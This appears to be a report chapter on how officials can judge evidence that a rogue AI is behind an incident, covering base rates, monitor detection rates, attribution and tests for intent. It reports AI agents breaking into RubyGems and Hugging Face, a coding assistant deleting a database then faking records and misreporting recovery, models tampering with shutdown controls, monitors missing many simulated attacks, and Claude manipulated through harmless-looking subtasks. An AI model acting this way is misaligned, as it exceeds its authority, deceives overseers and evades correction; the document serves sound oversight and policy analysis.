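Advisers calculate a likelihood ratio by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if the threat is real by the probability of seeing it if the threat is not real. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't change the odds that the threat is real, however alarming it looks.

The probability of seeing the evidence without a rogue AI has to account for every other possible cause, weighted by how common each one is. Strange traffic between data centres might be a hundred times more probable with a rogue AI than on an ordinary day. But a human intruder might produce the same traffic, and human intruders are common. Advisers who compare the threat only with an ordinary day will greatly overestimate how strongly the traffic points to a rogue AI.

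To combine the ratio with what the official believed beforehand, it is easiest to use odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

Suppose a real threat is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks a monitor makes. The monitor raises an alarm for 99% of real threats and in 0.1% of checks where there is no threat, so its likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 0.1%, or 990. In a million checks, there would be 100 real threats, and the monitor would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm is real would therefore be 99 in roughly 1,099, or about 9%.

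People tend to expect a much higher figure from a monitor that is "99% accurate". They overlook the base rate, which is how common real threats are before anyone looks at the evidence. The same alarm can leave very different probabilities:

| Base rate | Probability after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

Nobody knows the base rate for rogue AI, and developers mostly describe the risk in words. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". By August the company had raised its rating of the corresponding risk to "low", although ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Two advisers could agree on either label while assuming base rates that differ by a factor of 100.

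Anthropic's search for further break-ins is a rare example with real numbers. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If each incident corresponds to one transcript and the first stage missed none, a flag raised the chance that a given transcript contained an incident from about 1 in 120 million to 1 in 2.3 million, a likelihood ratio of about 52. The first stage was a useful filter, but a flag from it alone would have been very weak grounds for drastic action.

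A probability of 9% is still enough for some measures. In the earlier examples, isolating one facility was worthwhile above 0.125%, so a single alarm would justify it. Cutting the national network was worthwhile only above 40%. Reaching 40% from a base rate of 1 in 10,000 takes a likelihood ratio of about 6,700, nearly seven times the alarm's.

Gruetzemacher's condition for the most drastic measures is "extremely high-confidence verification". If that means 95%, the odds that an uncontrolled system is present have to reach 19 to 1. They start at 1 to 9,999, so the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 190,000.

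Hardly any single source could reach a ratio of 190,000. Even if it caught every real threat, it would have to raise a false alarm less than once in 190,000 checks, and showing this would take hundreds of thousands of checks. Several independent channels could more realistically reach that ratio together, because their ratios multiply. Three channels with ratios of about 58 each would be enough. An official who already had the alarm, with its ratio of 990, would need two more channels with ratios of about 14 each.

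Even a ratio of 58 is partly a guess. Investigators can measure how often a sign appears when nothing is wrong, because they have plenty of normal days to examine. But they have no real cases of a rogue AI, so they have to use simulations to estimate how often the sign appears when one is present.

### When the channels share one log

Multiplying the ratios works only if the channels are independent, meaning that one channel's result would not help someone who already knew whether the threat was real to predict another's.

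Suppose three teams report the same suspicious access to a model's weights, each with a likelihood ratio of 58. If they checked three separate sources, the probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 95%. If they all read the same log entry, they have only one piece of evidence, and the probability rises to 0.6%. The briefing might look the same in both cases, because all three teams agree in each.

Teams that examine different parts of one log do better, but only up to a limit. Suppose the log has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that would produce all the suspicious signs. The combined ratio then cannot exceed 1,000, and the probability cannot exceed about 9%, however many teams study the log. The chance of such an error would have to be below 1 in 190,000 for the log to support 95% confidence. The official should also allow for deliberate tampering, since falsified records were part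 of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

A shared setting can cause the same problem as a shared log. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off Anthropic's biological filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so anyone who checked that record for signs of trouble would have found nothing.

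Outside reviewers are not necessarily independent either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one part of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and that their review is relatively lightweight. They could find mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning, but they had no separate measurements to check its facts against. An outside expert who endorses a developer's summary during an emergency would be in the same position.

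AI systems now do much of the checking, which may be another reason the checks aren't independent. Claude models reviewed the flagged transcripts in Anthropic's search and also monitor the company's internal agents. If related models tend to overlook the same things, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than its error rate alone would indicate.

Records from different organisations are more promising because they come from different instruments, and an intruder would have to compromise every organisation to falsify them all. For example, a data centre can measure how hard its processors are working, a network operator can record traffic, and a victim has its own server logs. Missile-warning officers similarly look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor.

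Records with separate owners can still all mislead for the same reason. A large but legitimate computing job could use more processing power, send unusual traffic and read a model's weights, all at the same time, so three accurate records would point to the same wrong conclusion. Before multiplying the ratios, advisers should ask whether one ordinary event could explain all the evidence.

### The seven indicators

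The most systematic list of warning signs comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose seven indicators, adapting a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to warn of missile launches and troop build-ups. Ordinary faults can resemble each of these indicators.

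| Indicator | What it means | An ordinary look-alike (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | Incomplete or inconsistent records of a model's reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems | Flattery that a model learned from users' ratings |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | A confident factual error |
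| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Software that restarts automatically after a crash |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what people allowed | A permission that somebody set wrongly |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake | Poor performance on an unfamiliar task |
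| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less truthful or less compliant in use | The effects of a routine update |

They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, from an indication, a documented case in which it did. An adviser can use the indicators to decide what to watch for and the indications to judge what is happening. The distinction is useful in a briefing, where an adviser who says "the system may be acquiring resources" should be able to say whether somebody has recorded it doing so or whether it is only something such a system might do.

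Some of the documented indications come from laboratory experiments and from incidents involving quite different systems. A paper showing that some model resisted shutdown in a test counts as a documented indication of self-preservation, but it is not evidence that today's traffic comes from a model resisting shutdown. It may reasonably raise the official's estimate of the base rate for similar models, but the official would still need separate evidence about the present case.

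Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared, some in systems people use every day. They also write that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both may well be true, and together they suggest that the indicators are poor at distinguishing real threats from false alarms, because a sign that is fairly common when nobody has lost control cannot have a very high likelihood ratio.

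Suppose each of the seven indicators appears in 90% of rogue systems and 30% of systems with ordinary faults, a likelihood ratio of 3. If all seven appeared and were independent, their combined ratio would be about 2,200, which would raise the probability that the system is rogue from a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 18%. The real figure would be lower because the indicators are not independent, since a scheming system would almost certainly deceive people and would probably also try to avoid correction.

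One of IST's cases shows the difficulty. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case, but acknowledge that it was isolated and quickly contained. The description of Level 4 on their 0-to-5 warning scale includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. This incident had all of these features except that it was not widespread. An official who treated any one of them as sufficient would have rated it Level 4, the second-highest level.

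At Level 5, the top of the scale, control mechanisms have broken down, corrective measures do not work, and options for containment are limited. This is much closer to loss of control as Gruetzemacher defines it, but if the official can be certain only at Level 5, that certainty comes too late to help them decide on containment.

Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the most useful of the seven for verification. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link it to things an investigator can look up, including unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions and attempts to copy data out. Someone other than the developer may also hold records of these events. Identifying scheming or goal misgeneralisation requires a judgement about a model's goals, so these two are more useful for deciding which systems to watch closely than for confirming that one has escaped.

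### How much monitors catch

A developer's own monitoring is one likely source of a first alarm. An appendix to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), summarised by ai.rud.is, describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. AI models read records of what other models have done, after the fact. One monitor sees only the output, while a second also sees the instructions. Together they examine all of one category of traffic and as little as 0.02% of another. The second monitor reads roughly half of the text from the software that runs AI agents. A further stage removes likely false positives, and about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers.

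These figures measure how much the monitors read, not how much misbehaviour they recognise. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives results on recognition from an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic prepared 40 simulated attacks and ran the monitoring over them ten times. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only 8 were caught every time.

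Axios also gives the company's figure that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. An attack counted as caught if the monitoring detected it at least once in ten attempts, but a monitor in normal use might get only one attempt. Of the 40 attacks, the monitoring missed 20 in every trial, caught 8 in every trial, and caught the other 12 between one and nine times each. A single run therefore caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average.

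Ten runs of the check together still missed 50% of attacks. If each run had missed attacks independently, the ten together would have missed at most about 7%. The monitoring evidently missed many of the same attacks each time, so ten runs provided much less assurance than ten independent channels would.

Actual performance could be worse than these figures, because a flagged case may never be reviewed by a person. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. The paper also gives little weight to OpenAI's statement that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious cases, the monitor may still miss subtle ones. GovAI recommends that companies publish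 the share of simulated attacks that reach human review, which an official would want to know.

Simulated attacks also stay the same, while a real adversary could adapt. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, describes further improvements to the company's monitoring and containment. The older detection rates may therefore be out of date, but nobody should assume they have improved until someone measures them again.

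Interpreting an alarm requires knowing the monitor's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate. If a monitor catches 40% of attacks, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 400 when the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, but only 8 when the rate is 5%. The figures in Axios don't include a false-alarm rate, so they are more useful for interpreting the absence of an alarm.

### What silence from a monitor means

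The likelihood ratio of silence is the chance that the monitor stays silent when there is a threat, divided by the chance that it stays silent when there is none. If the monitor misses half of threats and rarely raises false alarms, this ratio is close to one half, so silence roughly halves the odds of a threat. An official who thought the probability of a threat was 50% should lower it to about 33%, and one who thought it was 20% should lower it to about 11%.

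That can be enough to change a decision, since the absence of an alert would lower a probability of 50% to below the 40% threshold for cutting the national network. But this holds only if the monitor was reading the relevant traffic. If it samples 0.2% of that traffic and the threat appears in a single record, it would raise no alert 99.8% of the time, even if it recognises every threat it sees. The official should then hardly adjust the estimate.

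In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice seriously misbehaving models, because the company did not notice that its cybersecurity tests had reached the open internet or that models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* confirms that the company began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. This is a fair criticism of how much Anthropic was monitoring, but it doesn't show how well the monitors perform on the traffic they cover.

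A deliberate search can also leave gaps. Anthropic's initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering material for METR. "We searched and found nothing else" is therefore useful to an official only if the report also states what the search covered and what share of planted examples it would have found there.

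### Finding every copy

One convincing example is enough to confirm that a rogue AI exists. To confirm that they have found all of it, investigators need evidence about every place it might be, including places where they found nothing. They therefore have to rely heavily on the absence of any sign of the AI, which has all the weaknesses just described.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat locating a rogue AI as a separate problem in emergency shutdown. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. Investigators would need to find the hardware the system is running on, for example by tracing its internet address. In the optimistic scenario, the system has spread only to a few data centres, which are easy to locate and switch off. In the pessimistic one, many copies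 are running on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Barnett and colleagues conclude that tracking the system down "could be very difficult or effectively impossible".

The chance of finding every copy of a system falls quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose a search has a 99% chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. It has a 90% chance of finding all of them if there are 10, a 37% chance if there are 100, and almost no chance if there are 1,000. In practice the misses would probably be related, since a search that misses one copy is likely to miss others on the same kind of machine. If one surviving copy can spread again, finding 99% of them may only postpone the problem.

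Searching widely also brings back the base-rate problem. Suppose investigators scan 10 million home computers, 100 of which are running the system. They use the same monitor as before, which catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. They would find 99 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 computers that aren't running the system, so just under 1% of the flagged computers would be running it. Cutting off every flagged computer would do a lot of unnecessary harm and still leave one copy running.

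Barnett and colleagues suggest that watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output) and tools that detect AI-written text might help. These could link a message to a model, but investigators would still have to trace the message to a machine. Watermarks also help only if the model's output contains them.

Better records of where computing power is located would help more. In their July 2025 assessment, Barnett and colleagues saw no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips or to inspecting data centres periodically. They gave their lowest readiness rating, meaning that no working prototype exists, to chips that report their own location and to monitoring consumer computers. An inventory of data centres could therefore make a search of them fairly complete, while leaving home computers almost unsearched. This gap matters less if the model needs many specialised chips, because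 there are then far fewer places to look.

Investigators could estimate how many copies they have missed by searching twice with different methods, as ecologists do when counting animals. Suppose one method finds 60 copies and another finds 50, with 30 copies on both lists. The first method found 30 of the second method's 50, or 60%, so it probably found about 60% of all copies, which implies a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 80 different copies, so about 20 remain unfound. But if both methods rely on the same signature in network traffic, they will tend to find the same copies. The large overlap will then bring the estimated remainder close to zero, and the official may order containment believing the list is complete.

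## Identifying who or what is behind an attack

Attribution means establishing which actor, human or AI, is behind an event. The official could have a complete list of the machines involved and still not know who, if anyone, is directing them. The same break-ins could come from a foreign government, a criminal gang, a developer's test that went wrong, or a copy of a model that nobody controls. Drastic containment makes sense mainly in the last case, because in the others somebody can still stop the system.

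### How suspicion shaped the response in RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and simulated a meeting of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

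The players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

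In every run, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Essential partner |

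The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government that wrongly blamed China could mobilise against the country whose help it most needed while the AI continued to spread. If it instead blamed an AI for a Chinese attack, it might share its plans for defending its networks with the attacker.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a suspect data centre also had the lowest action threshold in the earlier examples, so the official has little reason to wait for attribution before ordering it.

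The players said, however, that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. An official in that position may be tempted to settle on a culprit too early.

The exercise is good evidence of how experienced people reason about such an attack, but it cannot show which response would have worked. The organisers also announced in the second half that AI agents were responsible, so the players never had to take the hardest step of deciding how much evidence of that would be enough.

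### From technical traces to a political judgement

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide attribution into three layers. Technical analysts establish how the intruders got in and what they did. Operational analysts combine those findings with other intelligence and develop competing explanations of what kind of operation it was. At the strategic level, senior analysts and political leaders judge who was responsible and why.

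Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next. A log file can show how an intruder entered a network, but rarely why. An adviser may therefore have excellent evidence that a particular program copied itself to a server but very little about who sent it.

Many of the traces investigators rely on come from human habits and may be less useful when an AI agent carries out the attack.

| Trace | How investigators have used it | With an AI agent (illustrative) |
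|---|---|---|
| Working hours | US prosecutors found that the activity of five accused Chinese officers matched Shanghai business hours | The agent can work around the clock, though a person who approves its steps may not |
| Language | Slang in a spying program called Careto suggested Spanish speakers | A model can write in almost any language |
| Reused code | Two rare programs, Stuxnet and Duqu, shared code that few people had | Tools that anyone can download point to nobody in particular |
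| Targets | Credit card data suggests criminals, and military plans suggest an intelligence agency | Still informative if a person chose the targets |
| Mistakes | The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, reused a username linked to his real name | An agent may leave revealing labels, but they might identify only a model or a developer |

Rid and Buchanan warn that an attacker's working hours and language are fairly easy to fake. This could be a particular problem here because a government that wanted to avoid blame might disguise its own attack as the work of a runaway AI.

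Claims of responsibility deserve the same suspicion. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014), an article in a US Air Force journal, describes a series of attacks on large American banks. An Islamist group claimed responsibility, a US senator blamed Iran, and researchers disagreed about whether the group was responsible. A message supposedly from a rogue AI would likewise not prove that an AI was behind an attack.

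Evidence from outside the computers can help a great deal. When intruders broke into US defence and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators combined digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and aerial images of suspect buildings. They eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. If a state were directing an AI, its agencies might have discussed the operation in messages that investigators could intercept. Finding such messages would be strong evidence that the AI had not gone rogue. Finding none would be only weak evidence that it had, because a careful state would leave few messages to find.

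Rid and Buchanan conclude that governments decide for themselves when attribution is good enough to act on, and that this depends on the stakes. Their conclusion is consistent with requiring different levels of certainty for different containment measures. They also expect attribution to be worse when investigators have less time, have less skill, or face a more sophisticated adversary. All three conditions could apply to a rogue AI. An adviser who already suspects a rival country may read ambiguous evidence as pointing to it.

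### The RubyGems flood

RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby, stopped accepting new accounts for four days in May 2026 because of a flood of malicious packages. No one publicly linked the flood to OpenAI until four months later.

In May, people described the same events very differently. A member of the RubyGems security team called them a "major malicious attack", and The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who was behind it. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* treated RubyGems staff as the target. A board member of Ruby Central, the organisation behind RubyGems, described the events as a coordinated spam campaign, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *GemStuffer* (2026), a security briefing, blamed "threat actors" targeting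 the British government's public servers.

In September, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx concluded that OpenAI's own agents had published the packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* describes how the packages worked. When someone uploads a package to RubyGems, a separate service called RubyDoc automatically prepares its documentation. The agents hid instructions in their packages that made RubyDoc's servers collect documents that were already public from British government websites. The agents then uploaded those documents to RubyGems in new packages.

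Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, lists three pieces of evidence for the researchers' conclusion:

- Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address.
- The agents collected similar files, using similar tricks, to agents that had misused some little-used wikis, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own.
- A language model appeared to have written the code.

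The third piece shows little about who was responsible, since anyone can use a language model to write code. The first is better evidence and was available early, but it is easy to fake. A public record of one package, OSV's *Malicious code in chatoaitestsvn1778552651 (RubyGems)* (2026), dates from July 7 and does not identify a culprit. The digits in the package's name, read as a standard computer timestamp, correspond to the early hours of May 12, during the flood.

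Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki incident most convincing, and he is probably right. Anyone trying to frame OpenAI in May would have had to imitate methods that the researchers did not describe publicly until September.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026) reports that the company said this happened during a training run. OpenAI's confirmation is much stronger evidence than the labels, because the company can check its own records and had little reason to accept blame falsely. Its claim that the agents used the platform to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information" deserves more caution, because the researchers found that agents had also tried to steal other users' access keys through a flaw that nobody else discovered until July. RubyGems found no evidence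 that they had succeeded, though the researchers could not rule it out.

According to the researchers, OpenAI had not previously told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison suggests that the company either had been unable to find the incident in its own records or had found it and kept quiet. Either way, an official who waited for a developer to come forward would have waited for months.

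According to Rid and Buchanan, one reason such a case might stay unsolved for so long is that organisations seldom pay for a thorough investigation when the damage looks small. A national emergency would attract far more investigators, but they would have far less time. The official in the opening example had only hours.

### Stating probability and confidence separately

Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500'den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı* reports that RubyGems stressed its data were not enough to prove that AI agents had made the packages. TechRadar, however, credited the researchers' report to RubyGems itself, so an adviser who read only that article would have thought the victim had identified OpenAI independently.

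The researchers and RubyGems were not necessarily contradicting each other. A claim can be probable even when the evidence for it is thin, and US intelligence analysts have a rule for reporting this. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to express probability in fixed terms:

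| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike probability, describes the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. Analysts are not allowed to state a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

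Before OpenAI's confirmation, a careful adviser might have written: "OpenAI's agents likely published the packages. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests mainly on labels that anyone could have typed and on a resemblance to one other incident." After the confirmation, the adviser could have raised both the probability and the confidence level. The adviser could also have said with high confidence that there was almost no chance that the packages came from a copy with no operator, which shows that high confidence can accompany a very low probability.

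The reverse combination, a high probability with low confidence, is harder to defend. NIU (2024), the US intelligence agencies' university, gives the example of analysts who say one country will almost certainly invade another but have low confidence in that judgement. NIU calls this nonsensical because poor evidence can't support near certainty. It also criticises ICD 203 for never defining the confidence levels, which has led agencies to apply them differently. An official who hears "moderate confidence" should therefore ask what the adviser means by it.

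Fixed terms can also hide the number that a decision depends on, so the official needs the adviser's actual estimate. "Unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%, so it could mean a probability on either side of the 40% threshold for cutting the national network. Even "almost no chance" would be enough to justify isolating one facility.

The action threshold depends on probability, not confidence, but confidence helps the official decide whether to wait. Suppose two advisers each put the chance of a rogue AI at 50%. One has examined every available record, while the other is waiting for a developer's logs that could move the estimate to 10% or 90%. The second adviser is less confident, and the official has more to gain by waiting for the logs, provided the delay does not make containment much less likely to work.

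### A human operator who does little of the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that a victim could easily have mistaken for an AI acting alone. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

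The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its findings.

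The operators persuaded the model to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security companies testing defences. They also broke the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Someone reading the transcript of one task would learn little about the campaign, and even someone reading the complete transcript might conclude that the model was acting on innocent instructions.

At its peak, the system made thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second. No person could type that fast, so software was doing the work, but a person could still have been in charge. A rogue AI and an AI with a human supervisor could both work at that speed, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations would be close to 1. The brief approvals are much better evidence of a supervisor, but a victim would probably not see them.

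Anthropic had records of the campaign because the group used its service. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts as it identified them, notifying victims and working with authorities. If the group had run a model on its own computers, no developer would have had those records. Anthropic's report describes the operation in detail but does not explain how the company linked the group to the Chinese state, so outsiders can assess the claim that people directed the AI more easily than the claim about which government employed them.

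### Telling the four cases apart

GTG-1002 and RubyGems are examples of two of the four cases an official might have to distinguish. The table gives illustrative evidence for each.

| Case | Evidence that would point to it | Who can stop it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state using an AI | Targets of intelligence or military value, human approval at important steps | The state | Close accounts, warn victims, confront the government |
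| A criminal using an AI | Ransom demands, theft of data that is easy to sell | The criminal | Close accounts, involve the police |
| A developer's own agent acting outside its instructions | Matching records of training runs or tests | The developer | Have the developer end the run |
| A copy with no operator | A model running on computers whose owners did not install it, with no sign of anyone directing it | Nobody, by ordinary means | Isolate the computers and search for more copies |

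The RubyGems agents belong in the third row. OpenAI did not intend them to flood the library, but they were running in its training process. RubyGems itself ended the flood by blocking the accounts and closing registration, so the incident fell well short of a loss of control.

The cases can also overlap. A criminal who steals a model might lose control of it, or a state's AI agent might keep spreading after its operators order it to stop. Investigators could then correctly identify who launched the system but find nobody who can call it off. The official should therefore ask who launched the system and whether that actor can still stop it.

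Confusing "an AI did this" with "nobody controls this" could badly distort the decision. Suppose advisers are 90% sure that an AI carried out an attack and divide the possibilities as follows.

| Explanation | Probability at first | Chance that developers find nothing in their records | Probability after they find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state using an AI | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| A criminal using an AI | 25% | 40% | 22% |
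| A developer's own agent | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| A copy with no operator | 5% | 100% | 11% |
| People working without AI | 10% | 100% | 22% |

The probability relevant to drastic containment is the 5% one, not the 90% one. If developers search their customer accounts and training runs and find nothing, it rises to only about 11%, because ruling out one explanation makes every other explanation more likely, including those in which a human operator runs a model on private computers. That is well below the 40% threshold for cutting the national network. To reach 40%, the advisers would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5. They might get it by finding a working copy on a hijacked server that nobody has logged in to since the copy arrived.

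A developer can also close a set of accounts or end a training run to see whether the attack stops. If it does, the model was probably running on that developer's service, and the official may not need to cut any networks, even if nobody yet knows who gave the orders. The attackers might only have paused, so investigators should keep watching. If the attack continues, the model is probably running somewhere else. That would make a copy with no operator more likely, but a state or a criminal could also be running the model on their own computers.

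## Judging whether the behaviour is deliberate

What happens after a developer closes the accounts behind an attack can also show whether the conduct is deliberate. The activity may stop. If it resumes an hour later from another provider, with a stolen key and a different method, whatever is behind it will probably work around the next measure too.

If the behaviour is a fault, the authorities can try measures one at a time, starting with the mildest, because a failed attempt loses little more than time. If the system is adapting to their measures, a failed attempt may give it a reason to copy itself elsewhere before the next one, so investigators would want to act on every known copy at once and plan over channels the system cannot read. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) consider a system that actively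 resists correction much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

### Defining intent by conduct

Intent here means a pattern of behaviour that serves a goal and adapts to obstacles. This definition does not require consciousness, so investigators can look for intent without deciding what, if anything, an AI system experiences.

In an article published in Romanian by Digi24 as *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. It keeps itself running, but nobody sees this as a threat, because the behaviour is simple and its designers built it in. The vacuum cleaner will probably go around a chair put in its way, but it will run down if somebody unplugs the charger. By the definition above, it has a very small amount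 of intent.

Intent is a matter of degree, and officials can judge it by how many kinds of obstacle a system can work around. Persistence alone shows little, because a program that restarts a crashed service will do so a thousand times, always in the same way. Some ordinary software also switches to backup servers when the main ones fail. This looks like adaptation but follows a plan that an engineer wrote, so the most informative obstacles are those that nobody would have planned for.

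Under this definition, a system that disables a shutdown program has intent whether its goal is to finish some accounts or to keep running indefinitely. The goal still helps to predict what happens next, since a system working on the accounts should stop resisting once they are finished.

### Tests for intent

Four other explanations can account for conduct that looks deliberate. Each makes a prediction that investigators can check.

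| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | The behaviour stops once the instructions state which order comes first | Change the instruction |
| Belief that the setting is a test | The behaviour changes with how realistic the setting looks | Make the setting more realistic and read the model's reasoning |
| Exploitation of a scoring rule | The behaviour stops once it no longer earns a better score | Remove the incentive |
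| Plain error | The behaviour is no more common when it would help, and no new route appears after investigators block the old one | Obstruct the path |

An AI system can exploit a scoring rule deliberately, to get a high score. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have been partly an example of this. Such a system could do a great deal of damage, but removing the reward might stop it.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) ran several of these tests side by side. The study gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to save the results of a computing job before a cost-control system ended it. The official procedure was to export the results or request more time, and the shortcut, which the rules forbade, was to tamper with the shutdown controls. Other versions of each task made the rule vague,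 permitted the shortcut, made the shortcut useless, or blocked the official procedure so that only the shortcut worked.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Plain error doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a random mistake should not become much more common when it is the only way to finish. But a blocked agent may also work for longer and so have more chances to make mistakes. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, so a result for one model may be weak evidence about another.

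Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues scored the runs by what had changed in the computer's files, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions. Investigators can still learn from the reasoning by comparing it with what the model did. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and gave the agents a tool for checking whether a request came from the authorised operator. In one set of tasks, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, yet few of the agents that gave this reason used the tool, although an agent really in doubt could have done so. In another set, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

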